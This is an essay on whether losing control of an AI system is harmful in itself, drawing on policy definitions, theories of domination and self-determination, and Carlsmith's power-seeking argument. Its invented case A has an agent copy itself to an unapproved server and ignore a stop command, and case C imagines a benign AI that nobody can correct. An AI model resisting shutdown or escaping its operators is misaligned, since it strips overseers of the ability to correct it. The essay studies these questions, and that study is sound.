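# Is losing control of an AI system a harm in itself, or only because of what follows?

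## What losing control means, and what counts as a harm

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the worry in the early days of computing, and it now appears in legislation and in AI companies' safety policies. Most of the attention goes to what an uncontrolled system might do next, including causing human extinction. But people can lose control of a system before it has hurt anyone or damaged anything, and sometimes they regain control before it does.

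People disagree about whether anything bad has happened once an AI system is out of control. Some think a loss, or an injustice, occurs the moment the system stops answering to anyone. Others think an uncontrolled system is like a car with bad brakes, which is only a danger until it hits something. The dispute matters most to people who must rank events by severity and decide which to report or deal with first. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) ignores a stop command and then sits idle, that could rank as a grave event or as a near miss. The ranking depends partly on the facts and partly on what "control" and "harm" mean.

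### The definitions used in policy

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and independent experts drafted a code of practice to help companies meet them. The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the Code, covers only the most advanced models and lists four systemic risks that their providers must look for. Three are fairly concrete: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the chapter ties to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

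The other leading definition comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international survey of research on AI safety by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026). It describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The report's glossary keeps an older phrase, "with no clear path to regaining control", which also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The two wordings are not quite equivalent. If the only way to stop a system were to cut the power to a whole country, there would be a clear path to regaining control, but taking it would be extremely costly.

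Neither the Code's definition nor the International Report's requires that the loss of control cause harm. A model that nobody can switch off fits the Code's definition even if it does nothing, and a system over which control cannot be regained fits the International Report's even if it is benign. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reads the International Report's definition more narrowly, as limited to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. That reading suits emergency planning, but the definition does not state that limit, and Gruetzemacher accepts in a footnote that permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

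The Code and the International Report differ on whether the loss of control is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the many existing definitions and identified these two as having the broadest consensus. They found that the Code does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the International Report, which then had only the "no clear path" wording, suggests that recovery may be impossible or extremely difficult. A loss that lasts an afternoon can therefore count under the Code but not under the International Report. Under the 2026 wording, people either never regain control or bear an enormous burden to do so. Either outcome matters, though it is not an injury.

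The European Commission's Code lists "risks from" losing control, which most naturally suggests that the loss is a source of harm, not the harm itself. The Code also calls for the list to be interpreted, in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm. Both points favour treating loss of control as a hazard, meaning a state or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. They don't settle the matter, because the Code counts risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to health and safety, and if losing control is itself a harm, it too has a probability and a severity.

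Some definitions include the consequences. Stix and colleagues quote one from the research organisation RAND, in which human oversight fails, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Older industries also use "loss of control" in both ways. In aviation it can cover any departure from the intended flight path, even if the aircraft lands safely, while in the nuclear industry it can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion.

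### Losing a system and losing what people care about

All of these definitions concern control over a machine. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find that too narrow, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. They define being in control as being able to set "plausibly attainable goals" and then achieve them reliably, where a goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. This excludes travelling faster than light, which is not attainable, and winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably. They also exclude foregone conclusions, so nobody is in control of the sunrise, because it would come anyway.

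A person or group needs four things to be in control in this sense. They must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs their plans, which engineers call requisite variety. And the people or machines they rely on must have goals that fit well enough with theirs. When any of these fails, a particular person or group loses some control at a particular level. A delivery company, for example, is still in control if its parcels arrive on time, even though it does not decide how its driver takes a corner.

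People can lose control of a system and still keep what they care about, and they can also lose what they care about while keeping control of the system. Chin and colleagues mention the AI-generated fake evidence that now swamps courts. Every program involved may have done exactly what its user asked, and no AI has taken control of anything, but the courts affected can no longer reliably find out what happened.

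Losing the ability to achieve one's goals is bad almost by definition, at least if the goals are decent, but the policy definitions are about losing the ability to steer a particular machine, which is not bad by definition. Chin and colleagues say that their account does not require people to control AI systems, provided that people keep control of the things that matter to them. Anyone who thinks that losing control of a system is bad in itself therefore needs a reason that does not depend on the harm of losing control of the courts or the food supply. The first half of the definition, the setting of goals, may provide one, because people may object to having something else decide how they live even when they like the results.

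### Harms, wrongs and kinds of value

Philosophers define harm in two standard ways. On the comparative account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the interest account, it harms them if it sets back an interest, something they have a stake in. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, find both ideas in the work of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. The two accounts give the same answer in most cases. A burglary, for example, leaves the victim worse off and sets back an interest in property.

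The comparative and interest accounts give different answers when a bad thing prevents a worse one. Suppose that a broken leg keeps a woman off a flight that crashes. The break set back her interest in a working leg, so it harmed her on the interest account. But she is better off than she would have been, so on the comparative account it did not. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. Something like it arises with AI, because a system that nobody can steer might still do people more good than one they could. On the comparative account, losing control would then not be a harm. On the interest account it might be, if people have an interest in control as such. Feinberg's examples of human interests include physical integrity, intellectual acuity and a certain amount of freedom, but being free is not obviously the same as having power over a machine. Freedom and control are most closely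 related where the machine could interfere in people's choices at will, a condition that political philosophers call domination.

A few people who work on AI safety classify loss of control as a harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Francesca Gomez the view that it belongs beside financial loss and loss of life, and that people should prevent it whatever else follows. In the paper's summary of her view, the harm is psychological. This weakens the claim, because a psychological harm is an effect on somebody's mind, and nobody suffers it if nobody notices the loss of control. On Feinberg's account, the distress would also have to be bad enough to impede an interest, since he classed lesser unpleasantness as mere "hurts".

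Barrett and colleagues use systems-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method in which analysts begin by identifying losses, the real-world outcomes they want to prevent, and hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those outcomes. They note that loss of control is more commonly treated as a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists a version of it as a loss: for an AI developer, "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase" appears beside lost revenue and lost reputation. But that doesn't establish that losing control is a harm in itself. The list records what developers and their executives regard as unacceptable, and people can find something unacceptable because of its consequences. Lost revenue, for example, is on the list even though hardly anyone wants revenue for its own sake.

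Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, as friendship is, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings, as revenue is. Many things, such as health, have both. Even if control has no final value, losing it could be a harm before anything else goes wrong. Money has only instrumental value, but a pickpocket who takes it harms the victim on the day of the theft, whether or not the victim had plans for the money.

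Wronging people is different from harming them. To wrong people is to treat them unjustly, in a way that Feinberg called "morally indefensible". A man who starts a fight and is hurt by someone defending himself has been harmed but not wronged. Diberardino and colleagues add that an earthquake cannot wrong anybody, although shoddy builders can wrong the people inside the houses. Wrongs can also occur without harm. If a neighbour takes a car overnight without asking and returns it clean with a full tank, the owner is no worse off but can still object. With AI, it is also unclear who would have committed the wrong. If an AI system, like an earthquake, cannot wrong anyone, then any wrong must have been done by the people who built or released something they could not stop.

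### Three views of the loss

On the intrinsic view, losing control of an AI system harms or wrongs people whatever happens next. Those who hold this view may value control for its own sake, or they may value the self-determination it protects, meaning the authority of a person or a people to decide how their own life goes. Either way, the loss is bad even if people soon regain control and welcome everything that follows.

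The option-value view also holds that people lose something as soon as they lose control, but for a different reason. Control lets them correct a mistake, switch the system off, or change their minds about what it is for. They may need some of these options later but don't yet know which. Losing the options is therefore an immediate loss, just as a homeowner loses something when the insurance lapses, even if the house never burns down.

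On the consequence view, losing control is bad only because of the damage it causes or makes more likely. Proponents consider both realised harm, which is damage that has occurred, and expected harm, which is possible damage multiplied by its probability. A one per cent chance of $10 million in damage is an expected harm of $100,000. Proponents disagree about what still counts as harm once the danger has passed without causing damage.

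The consequence view and the option-value view are similar, since both can treat control as a means. But lost options include chances to do better, such as a good use for the system that nobody has thought of yet, and a tally of damage leaves out those chances.

### Three invented cases

Real events tend to mix lost control with damage, so it helps to have some cases that pull them apart.

In case A, an AI agent copies itself to an unapproved server and ignores a stop command for six hours. It does nothing else. Its operators then shut it down, and the investigation costs them $20,000.

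In case B, an agent under full control carries out a mistaken instruction and causes $2 million of damage.

In case C, a system that nobody can ever correct keeps everyone safe and prosperous.

| Case | Ability to direct, modify or shut down the system | Regaining control extremely costly or impossible? | Cost or damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lost for six hours | No | $20,000 |
| B | Kept throughout | Control never lost | $2 million |
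| C | Lost for good | Yes | None |

Case A meets the Code's definition of loss of control but, at least in hindsight, not that of Bengio and colleagues, though three hours in, with the agent still running, its operators might fairly have said that they saw no clear path to regaining control. Case B meets neither definition. Chin and colleagues could still call it a failure of control, but the failure would be in the human part of the loop, where somebody chose the wrong instruction.

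Case C fits both policy definitions, but it is the difficult case. The people in it get what they want, but if they would be safe and prosperous whatever they did, they do not control their safety or prosperity, even in the wider sense of setting and achieving goals. Whether they control anything else depends on whether they can still choose new goals and reach them, which the case does not specify. In practice, nobody could be sure that a system beyond correction would stay benign, and someone who objects to case C for that reason is worried about consequences rather than the loss of control itself.

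## Arguments that losing control is bad whatever follows

Some people would object to the uncorrectable system in case C even if they were certain it would stay benign. One possible reason is that a power people cannot check makes them unfree, even when it treats them well. Another is that people have a claim to decide how their own lives go, and they lose something when anything else decides for them.

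### Freedom under a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree even when nobody is interfering with them. In his view, a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is still not free, because it can wander only for as long as the rider pleases. Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another if it could interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other, whether or not it ever does. Domination comes in degrees, since a master may have power over a few of a person's choices or nearly all of them.

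In Pettit's early work, power is "arbitrary" when its holder can use it without regard to the interests of the people it affects. In his later work, interference is arbitrary when the people subjected to it have no control over it. A judge who fines a speeding driver interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she acts under laws that he and other voters can change. A slaveholder dominates his slaves even if he never gives them an order.

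In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this account to AI far more intelligent than people. Many researchers hope to make such an AI friendly, but Sparrow thinks that under a friendly one people would still be something like pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out his argument in numbered steps, which amount to this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free under domination, so people should not want anything to dominate them.
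3. A superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, however friendly it was, so it would dominate them.
4. People should therefore not want even a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

The claim that a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary needs the most defence, and Sparrow considers several objections to it. The AI might interfere only for people's own good, but he replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask people what they want and listen to the answers. Sparrow says that governments do this too, but citizens are ultimately free because they can overthrow a government that stops listening, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Engineers might also try to build an AI incapable of acting against human interests. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could do it and wonders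 whether a machine with such fixed desires would count as an agent.

He also borrows a test from Pettit. Free citizens can look one another in the eye, whatever their differences in wealth, because none has to grovel. Nobody could relate to a superintelligence in that way.

The power to overthrow a government is much like the power to shut down a model, so Sparrow's argument is nearly an argument about loss of control as the EU's code of practice defines it. But people can lose control of a system without being dominated by it. A program that nobody can switch off has no power over anyone's choices if it runs on a computer connected to nothing. Domination can also occur without loss of control. If one company perfectly controls a system that everyone else depends on, it may dominate them through that system, and its ability to switch the system off doesn't make them any freer. So the argument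 applies only to systems with real power over people, and it supports control by the people affected rather than control as such.

The argument also depends on accepting Pettit's idea of freedom. On an older rival view, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, so the horse is free until the rider pulls the reins. Someone who holds that view can still dislike unchecked power because people who have it tend to use it, but that is a worry about consequences. Pettit adds that justice, democracy and sovereignty all require freedom. That is a good reason to want freedom, but the intrinsic view also requires that living without a master has value for its own sake.

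### The comparison with God

Luck replies to Sparrow by putting God in the place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's description of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. This God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could prevent it or remove God from power. If goodness does not excuse the dictator, it does not excuse God either. So if Sparrow is right, people should want God not to exist. Many people would find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would be glad to be wrong, and they have to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

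Luck accepts the premise that even a perfectly good ruler dominates people, though it is the obvious one to reject. Luck finds that Sparrow's reasons all apply to God, and grants that a friendly superintelligence would leave people less free. Luck instead rejects the premise that people should want to be free, or at least completely free, and argues that they should want as much freedom as they can have while still allowing something to dominate them for the right reasons.

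Luck supports the change with two imagined futures. In one, people build a friendly AI that cannot act against their interests. Its inventions make them decadent and fearful, and they attack every alien civilisation that might build a superintelligence, until they have destroyed or subjugated all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops these attacks. The second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power over their children that the children cannot control, because removing it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy.

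The story about the aliens does need a system beyond human control, since people bent on conquest would switch off anything that stood in their way. But the second future is better because a vast number of other beings survive, and a gain that large could outweigh a serious loss, so the story doesn't show that there was no loss. Luck is inconsistent about whether there is one. Luck says in one place that the benefits of interfering have to be weighed against the loss of freedom, which implies that there is a loss, but elsewhere that people have grounds for complaint only when something dominates them wrongly, which implies that there may be none. The intrinsic view is compatible with the first claim, because it needs to claim only that losing control is bad in one respect. The second claim would defeat it in case C.

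An AI also differs from God in that particular people would decide to build and release it, whereas nobody decided to create God. This bears on whether anyone does wrong, because everyone who had to live under the AI could ask what entitled those people to build and release it. A believer can welcome God's power and still object to a company that creates an AI with similar power.

### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

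In Pettit's account, one party dominates another only if it can interfere intentionally. A river that floods every spring limits what a farmer can do with her land, but it doesn't dominate her. If an AI system, like the river, can't interfere intentionally, Sparrow's argument fails, however powerful the system is.

Whether AI systems are agents depends on the definition of "agent". Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, notes that computer scientists apply the word to anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, while philosophers usually expect more. Domination probably does not require agency in the philosophers' fuller sense. The rider, unlike the river, can interfere or hold back depending on what he wants. A system that picks its actions because they serve a goal has something like that ability, even if it has no conscience or feelings.

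A company can dominate its workers even though hardly anyone thinks it has feelings or that its owners wrong it by closing it down. But a company acts through people, who can understand a complaint and feel ashamed, and an AI system may have no such people inside it. So a capable AI agent with goals could plausibly dominate people without being a moral agent, while a faulty control program in a power station could not.

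If the system cannot dominate anyone, perhaps its makers do. A company that can direct a powerful system has power over others through it. But once the company loses control, it can no longer use the system to interfere in people's lives as it pleases, so in that respect its domination has ended. People are then in much the same position as the farmer, except that somebody built the system that threatens them. The makers may well have wronged them, though philosophers disagree about whether exposing people to a risk is itself a form of domination.

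### Deciding how one's own life goes

People can lose authority over their own lives without having a master. Someone who asks an app what to eat, whom to date and which job to take, and always follows its recommendations, may be deciding very little herself. She could stop at any time, so no one is her master. If something has gone wrong, it is that she has lost some self-determination, which makes this a separate argument from Pettit's.

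Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that losing control is a harm even when the results are good. He imagines an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can perform a wide range of human tasks by itself, which acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. People hand over more and more of their decisions because deciding for themselves would bring worse results. A self-driving car, for example, might refuse to take its passenger to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Everyone is safer but no longer in charge of their own life, and Krook calls this a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

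To support this, Krook points to slaveholders in the American South who defended slavery by saying that their slaves were happy. Nearly everyone now rejects that defence, but people can reject it because it was false. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, saying that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook also says that people who lose their freedom cannot be truly happy. If so, slavery harmed people by depriving them of happiness, and the example doesn't show that losing autonomy is bad apart from its effects. To show that, the example would need slaves who really were happy. Most people would still condemn their enslavement, although some of the horror probably comes from knowing what slavery was actually like.

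His other comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian power over the life and money of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Krook suggests that a superior AI could put the whole human race under a conservatorship, and would be justified in doing so because people would make worse decisions than it would. But a court is supposed to ask whether a person can manage her affairs, and it shouldn't take them away from her just because her accountant could manage them better. Adults have a right to make some bad decisions. If that right is genuine, a well-meaning AI that took over would wrong them, or its makers would, even if every decision it made was better than theirs.

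The claim that nothing could compensate for the loss is much harder to accept. People give up some authority over their lives when they join an army or enter a monastery, and they often think the exchange worthwhile. But they have chosen it, and many of them can leave. The same is true of people who follow an app's advice. Once a person can't take back the decisions she has handed over, the arrangement seems more like a loss of self-determination than an exercise of it. Control matters to the argument because it keeps delegation from becoming permanent.

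*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that shared their goals might handle the world's problems much better. It adds that handing over control might even increase people's "effective control of the situation". This fits Chin and colleagues' broad account of control as the ability to set goals and reach them. Someone who values self-determination can accept all of this and still want to know who agreed to the handover. A generation that knowingly handed over control would be deciding for itself, but also for its grandchildren, who could not reverse the decision.

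### Self-government for peoples

Countries and communities claim self-determination too. A colony may have good roads and honest courts, and its people may still object that foreigners run it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could cause a similar loss of self-rule without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and voting and consumer choice could become weaker ways of steering them.

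People object to colonial rule partly because it insults them, since the rulers treat them as unfit to govern themselves. A machine that ends up in charge by accident insults nobody, but the rest of the objection still applies, because the people affected don't decide how they live together.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. Domination is illegitimate power over someone, unlike the power of a good basketball coach, who gives orders with the team's consent and for its benefit. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for instance because AI systems have taken the food, land or money that people need. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. In his example, people keep most of the Earth and live well there, while AI systems take over the rest of the galaxy and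 run a civilisation in which humans have no say.

Incapacitation is bad on any account, so it doesn't distinguish the intrinsic view from the others. Disenfranchisement is a better test, because people in the galaxy example may lack nothing they ever wanted. Bales mostly leaves open whether these losses are bad. He notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control, and that AI systems' greater influence might be just if they had moral status and greatly outnumbered people. He does mention the harm of domination in a footnote, as something to weigh against any benefits domination brings. Defenders of the intrinsic view can therefore use his distinctions to identify what people might lose, but they still have to show why losing it matters.

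### People who never had much control

One objection is that most people already have little control over the future. They did not choose their country's economic system or the direction of technology, and one vote rarely changes anything. When a company loses control of its AI agent, most people lose no power they had before, because they were never able to shut the agent down.

One reply is that disenfranchisement, in Bales's sense, concerns humanity's total influence, whether people exercise it through democratic consultation or one person exercises it as a dictator. Each person's share may be tiny, but the total is large, and an uncontrolled AI could take all of it. This answers the objection for humanity as a whole, but not for every person. A farm labourer under a brutal dictatorship loses very little if an AI system replaces the dictator, and it would be odd to tell him that he should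 mind because the dictator was human.

A better reply is that small amounts of power matter more than they seem to. Dictators grow old and die, and they need soldiers and tax collectors, who sometimes refuse to obey. Workers can strike. The public doesn't control the off switch on a company's AI agent, but a government can order the company to use it, and that order works only if somebody can still switch the agent off. A sufficiently capable system might need no human cooperation and never die, so the labourer would lose even his slim chance of a better government.

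The objection still shows that the self-determination argument applies more strongly to some people than to others. People who lose a working democracy have more to complain of than people who never had one. Existing powerlessness is unjust, which is a reason to give people more control, but it doesn't show that they lose much when a machine replaces rulers who ignored them.

### Control over tools, selves and persons

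Nyholm asks whether control over AI is ever good in itself, and he thinks the answer depends on what is controlling what. Self-control may be good in itself. The Stoics treated it as part of virtue, and Kant thought it could belong to a person's inner worth. Control over another person is usually bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. Control over a plain tool is good only for its results.

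If AI systems are plain tools, losing control of them is not bad in itself, because losing control of a tool is normally only risky and inconvenient. Nyholm thinks some AI systems may be more than tools, because people act through them, and a system that pursues its user's goals could count as an extension of the user's agency. Control over it would then be a kind of self-control. He compares losing control of such a system to getting drunk and losing control of a car. Organisations can fail in the same way, so a military unit that cannot control its own AI systems lacks collective self-control.

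The idea has some appeal, but it supports only the narrower claim that losing control is a fault, not that it is a harm in itself. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has behaved badly, but he has not harmed the people asleep in the houses he passed. If the same is true of a company that loses control of its AI agent, the company is at fault and may deserve criticism, but nobody else has yet lost anything.

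Control over AI systems that resemble people may have negative value. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks complete control over a very humanlike robot could be objectionable because it symbolises control over a person. Giving up control might be unsafe, so he recommends not building humanlike robots without a strong reason.

Both halves of that dilemma may be too stark. Hardly anyone wants complete control over an AI system, because directing its every move would defeat the purpose of having it. People want enough control to set limits and step in, and that much control over other people is often acceptable. Nyholm allows that it can be good for parents to have some control over their children. A ship's captain has considerable control over adult sailors and would be failing in her duty if she gave it up, but her authority covers the running of the ship,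 not the sailors' religion or their letters home. Control over an AI system that was a person, or looked like one, might be legitimate within similar limits.

The domination argument works best for AI systems that have enough agency to dominate people but too little moral standing for people to wrong them by switching them off. A plain tool isn't enough of an agent to dominate anyone. But the more a system resembles a person, the more an off switch in human hands looks like domination of the machine. The example of companies suggests that such in-between agents can exist. Nobody knows how many AI systems will fit that description.

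### Pope Leo's rule on human oversight

Some people insist on human control without arguing from a theory of freedom. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV spoke to scientists at a Vatican meeting on the future of AI. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he told them that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that those affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". The rule makes no exception for machines that decide well, which fits the view that losing control is bad in itself. It could also rest on consequences, as the absolute rule against drink-driving does, so whether the Pope holds that view depends more on his reasons than on his wording.

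His reasons are mixed. Catholic Culture reports his warning that someone whose name goes onto a target list or into a border control database may become "a mere data point". This is close to an intrinsic reason, because treating a person that way could be wrong even if the decision about them was correct. But it isn't really an objection to losing control, since a human official can also treat people as data points, and so can a weapon that its operators could recall at any moment.

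Other reasons concern consequences. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the Pope as preferring a reliable system to an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also called for ways to challenge decisions and remedy harm, and he opposed legal personhood for machines partly because it could leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". That last reason is harder to classify. Remedies matter only once there is harm, but people may also have a claim to an answer from whoever decides their fate, whether or not the decision hurts them.

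In May 2026 he also said that AI must be "disarmed". According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), he meant that it must be freed from the ways of thinking that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. An instrument has a user, so his fear here seems to be that the wrong people will control AI, rather than that people will lose control of it.

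### Harm and wrong in cases A and C

The agent in case A is out of control for six hours and does no damage. Whether it dominates anyone depends on what it could have done. An agent with no access to anything important has no power over people's choices. If it could have read the staff's email and stopped their pay, they were subject for six hours to a power they could not check, and on Pettit's account that is domination even though the agent never used the power. But the domination would be slight and brief, and it is hard to believe that six hours under a power nobody noticed set back anyone's interest in freedom enough to count as a harm. The $20,000 spent on the investigation is more clearly a harm, but an ordinary financial one.

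The self-determination argument applies even less to case A, since the only effect on anyone's life was a difficult afternoon for some engineers. The operators may have lacked the organisational self-control that Nyholm describes. If the agent copied itself to another company's server, they may also have wronged that company, much as the neighbour who borrows a car without asking wrongs its owner. But the wrong would then be the use of someone else's property, and an agent that its operators could have stopped at any time might have done the same.

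Case C is much more promising for the intrinsic view. A system that keeps everyone safe must be able to stop people from hurting one another, so it has power over their choices, and nobody can ever take that power away. If the system is enough of an agent to dominate people, it dominates everyone permanently. On the interest account of harm, this domination harms people if they have an interest in living without a master, even though the system also brings them great benefits. On the comparative account, it harms them only if the freedom they lose is worth more to them than the safety and prosperity they gain. That may well be false for people who would otherwise live in poverty or at war.

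The stronger charge in case C is that somebody has wronged the people living under the system. If its makers knew that nobody could ever correct it, they decided how everyone would live without asking. The charge is weaker if everyone alive agreed after a fair and informed debate, but it doesn't disappear, because later generations would have no way out. Every generation inherits a constitution it did not write, but can usually amend it. If the system got out of control through an accident that no one could have foreseen, and is too simple a machine to dominate anybody, these arguments don't show that anyone was wronged in case C. Only the self-determination argument still implies a loss, because people could not change the conditions they lived under, even if those conditions were good.

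## Arguments that only the consequences count, and whether a risk is itself a harm

On the consequence view, the people in case C have lost nothing that matters, because the power to correct the system was valuable only as protection against harm. People who hold this view may still think that losing control would almost certainly lead to disaster. But they have to show that it would, because they don't consider the loss of control a disaster in itself.

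### Losing power and losing the future

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this gap explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He set out six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. He put 40 per cent on the fifth, that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all humans, and 95 per cent on the sixth, that this would be an existential catastrophe. He loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have.

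The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Carlsmith compared their median answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise (by 2070, and given the premises above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
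| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's first five figures gives a 5.4 per cent chance that people permanently lose power to AI, and including the sixth lowers this only to 5.1 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The superforecasters gave their overall figure separately, and multiplying their six answers would give only about 0.2 per cent.

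The two columns differ most on the last premise. The median superforecaster thought that if nearly all humans permanently lost power to AI, it would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to the superforecasters here because he considers the question "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics". He is right that a good forecasting record is little help with ethics, but part of the question is a forecast. Someone might answer 40 per cent because they expect AI systems to treat people well, or because they think a world run by AI would be valuable however it treated people.

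Most of the philosophers and AI researchers who reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report were closer to him. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the last premise 50 per cent, Ben Garfinkel 75 and Christian Tarsney 80. Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad both gave it 98 per cent, although Kokotajlo put the chance of the whole argument coming true at 65 per cent and Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent. People can therefore agree that permanent disempowerment would be terrible while disagreeing about nearly everything else in the argument. One anonymous reviewer gave the last premise far below 0.1 per cent but may have misread the question.

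The reviewers may have different reasons for their figures. One who gives 98 per cent may expect uncontrolled systems to kill people, or may think that a humanity without power has already lost most of what made its future worth having. Someone who holds the intrinsic view could even reject the premise, if they thought the harm of losing control was small compared with everything else the future might contain. So the figures don't show how many reviewers hold the consequence view. The structure of the argument is more informative, because a separate sixth premise makes sense only if something remains to be shown once people have lost power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

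The size of the gap depends on what people have lost. In Bales's example, people live well on Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy, which is a much milder loss than starvation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adopts Bales's point that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe, and adds that few versions of the argument include much explanation of what "power" means.

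### What counts as lost potential

The usual definitions of existential catastrophe refer to a loss of potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covers both the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Neither definition mentions human control, and both allow for a good future without it. An AI civilisation would arguably be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Carlsmith notes that Ord says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. If AI systems that were moral agents took over and built something wonderful, their success could count as humanity's. On these definitions, a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it leads to a much worse future than people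 could otherwise have had.

Ord deliberately doesn't specify how to measure humanity's potential. One option is to use the value of the best future still open to humanity. Carlsmith points out that if a future can be "open" however unlikely it is, marvellous futures stay open after a takeover, since the AI systems could choose to create them, just as someone could jump out of a window even if they have no intention of doing so. Another option is to call any drastic fall in the expected value of the future an existential catastrophe. But then astronomers' discovery that the universe is much smaller than they thought could count as one.

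An obvious fix is to count only the futures that people themselves could still choose. A permanent takeover would then destroy humanity's potential as soon as it happened, whatever the AI systems did next. But this makes human control part of the definition of potential, so the definition can't also be evidence that losing control is bad. Someone content with case C will say that potential in this sense isn't worth wanting for its own sake.

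### Disempowerment without a disaster

Carlsmith's argument involves AI systems that seek power, though not necessarily a single system that rules the world. He compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, who are disempowered relative to humans even though no single human or institution governs them. The comparison fits well with the view that only consequences count. Chimpanzees suffer from human power mainly because people hunt them and destroy their forests. It is much less clear that a chimpanzee in a large, well-protected reserve is worse off because people could take the reserve away.

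Kulveit and colleagues argue that the gradual loss of influence they describe could lead to an existential catastrophe without a power grab or any single transformative advance in AI. They want the development of society's fundamental systems to remain "meaningfully guided by human values and preferences". Their conclusion is compatible with two views of why this guidance matters. If it matters because unguided economies would eventually stop feeding people, their argument rests on consequences that develop slowly. If it matters in itself, losing it is already much of the catastrophe, and a premise like Carlsmith's sixth adds little.

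Gradual loss of control also complicates Carlsmith's condition that the disempowerment be unintentional. A company may deliberately replace its staff and a ministry may deliberately hand its planning to an AI system, but nobody decides on the total effect, so it is unintended. His premise also requires the disempowerment to be permanent, which is harder to establish for a slow process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence shrinks. If a weakened society couldn't sustain that progress, people might regain some influence.

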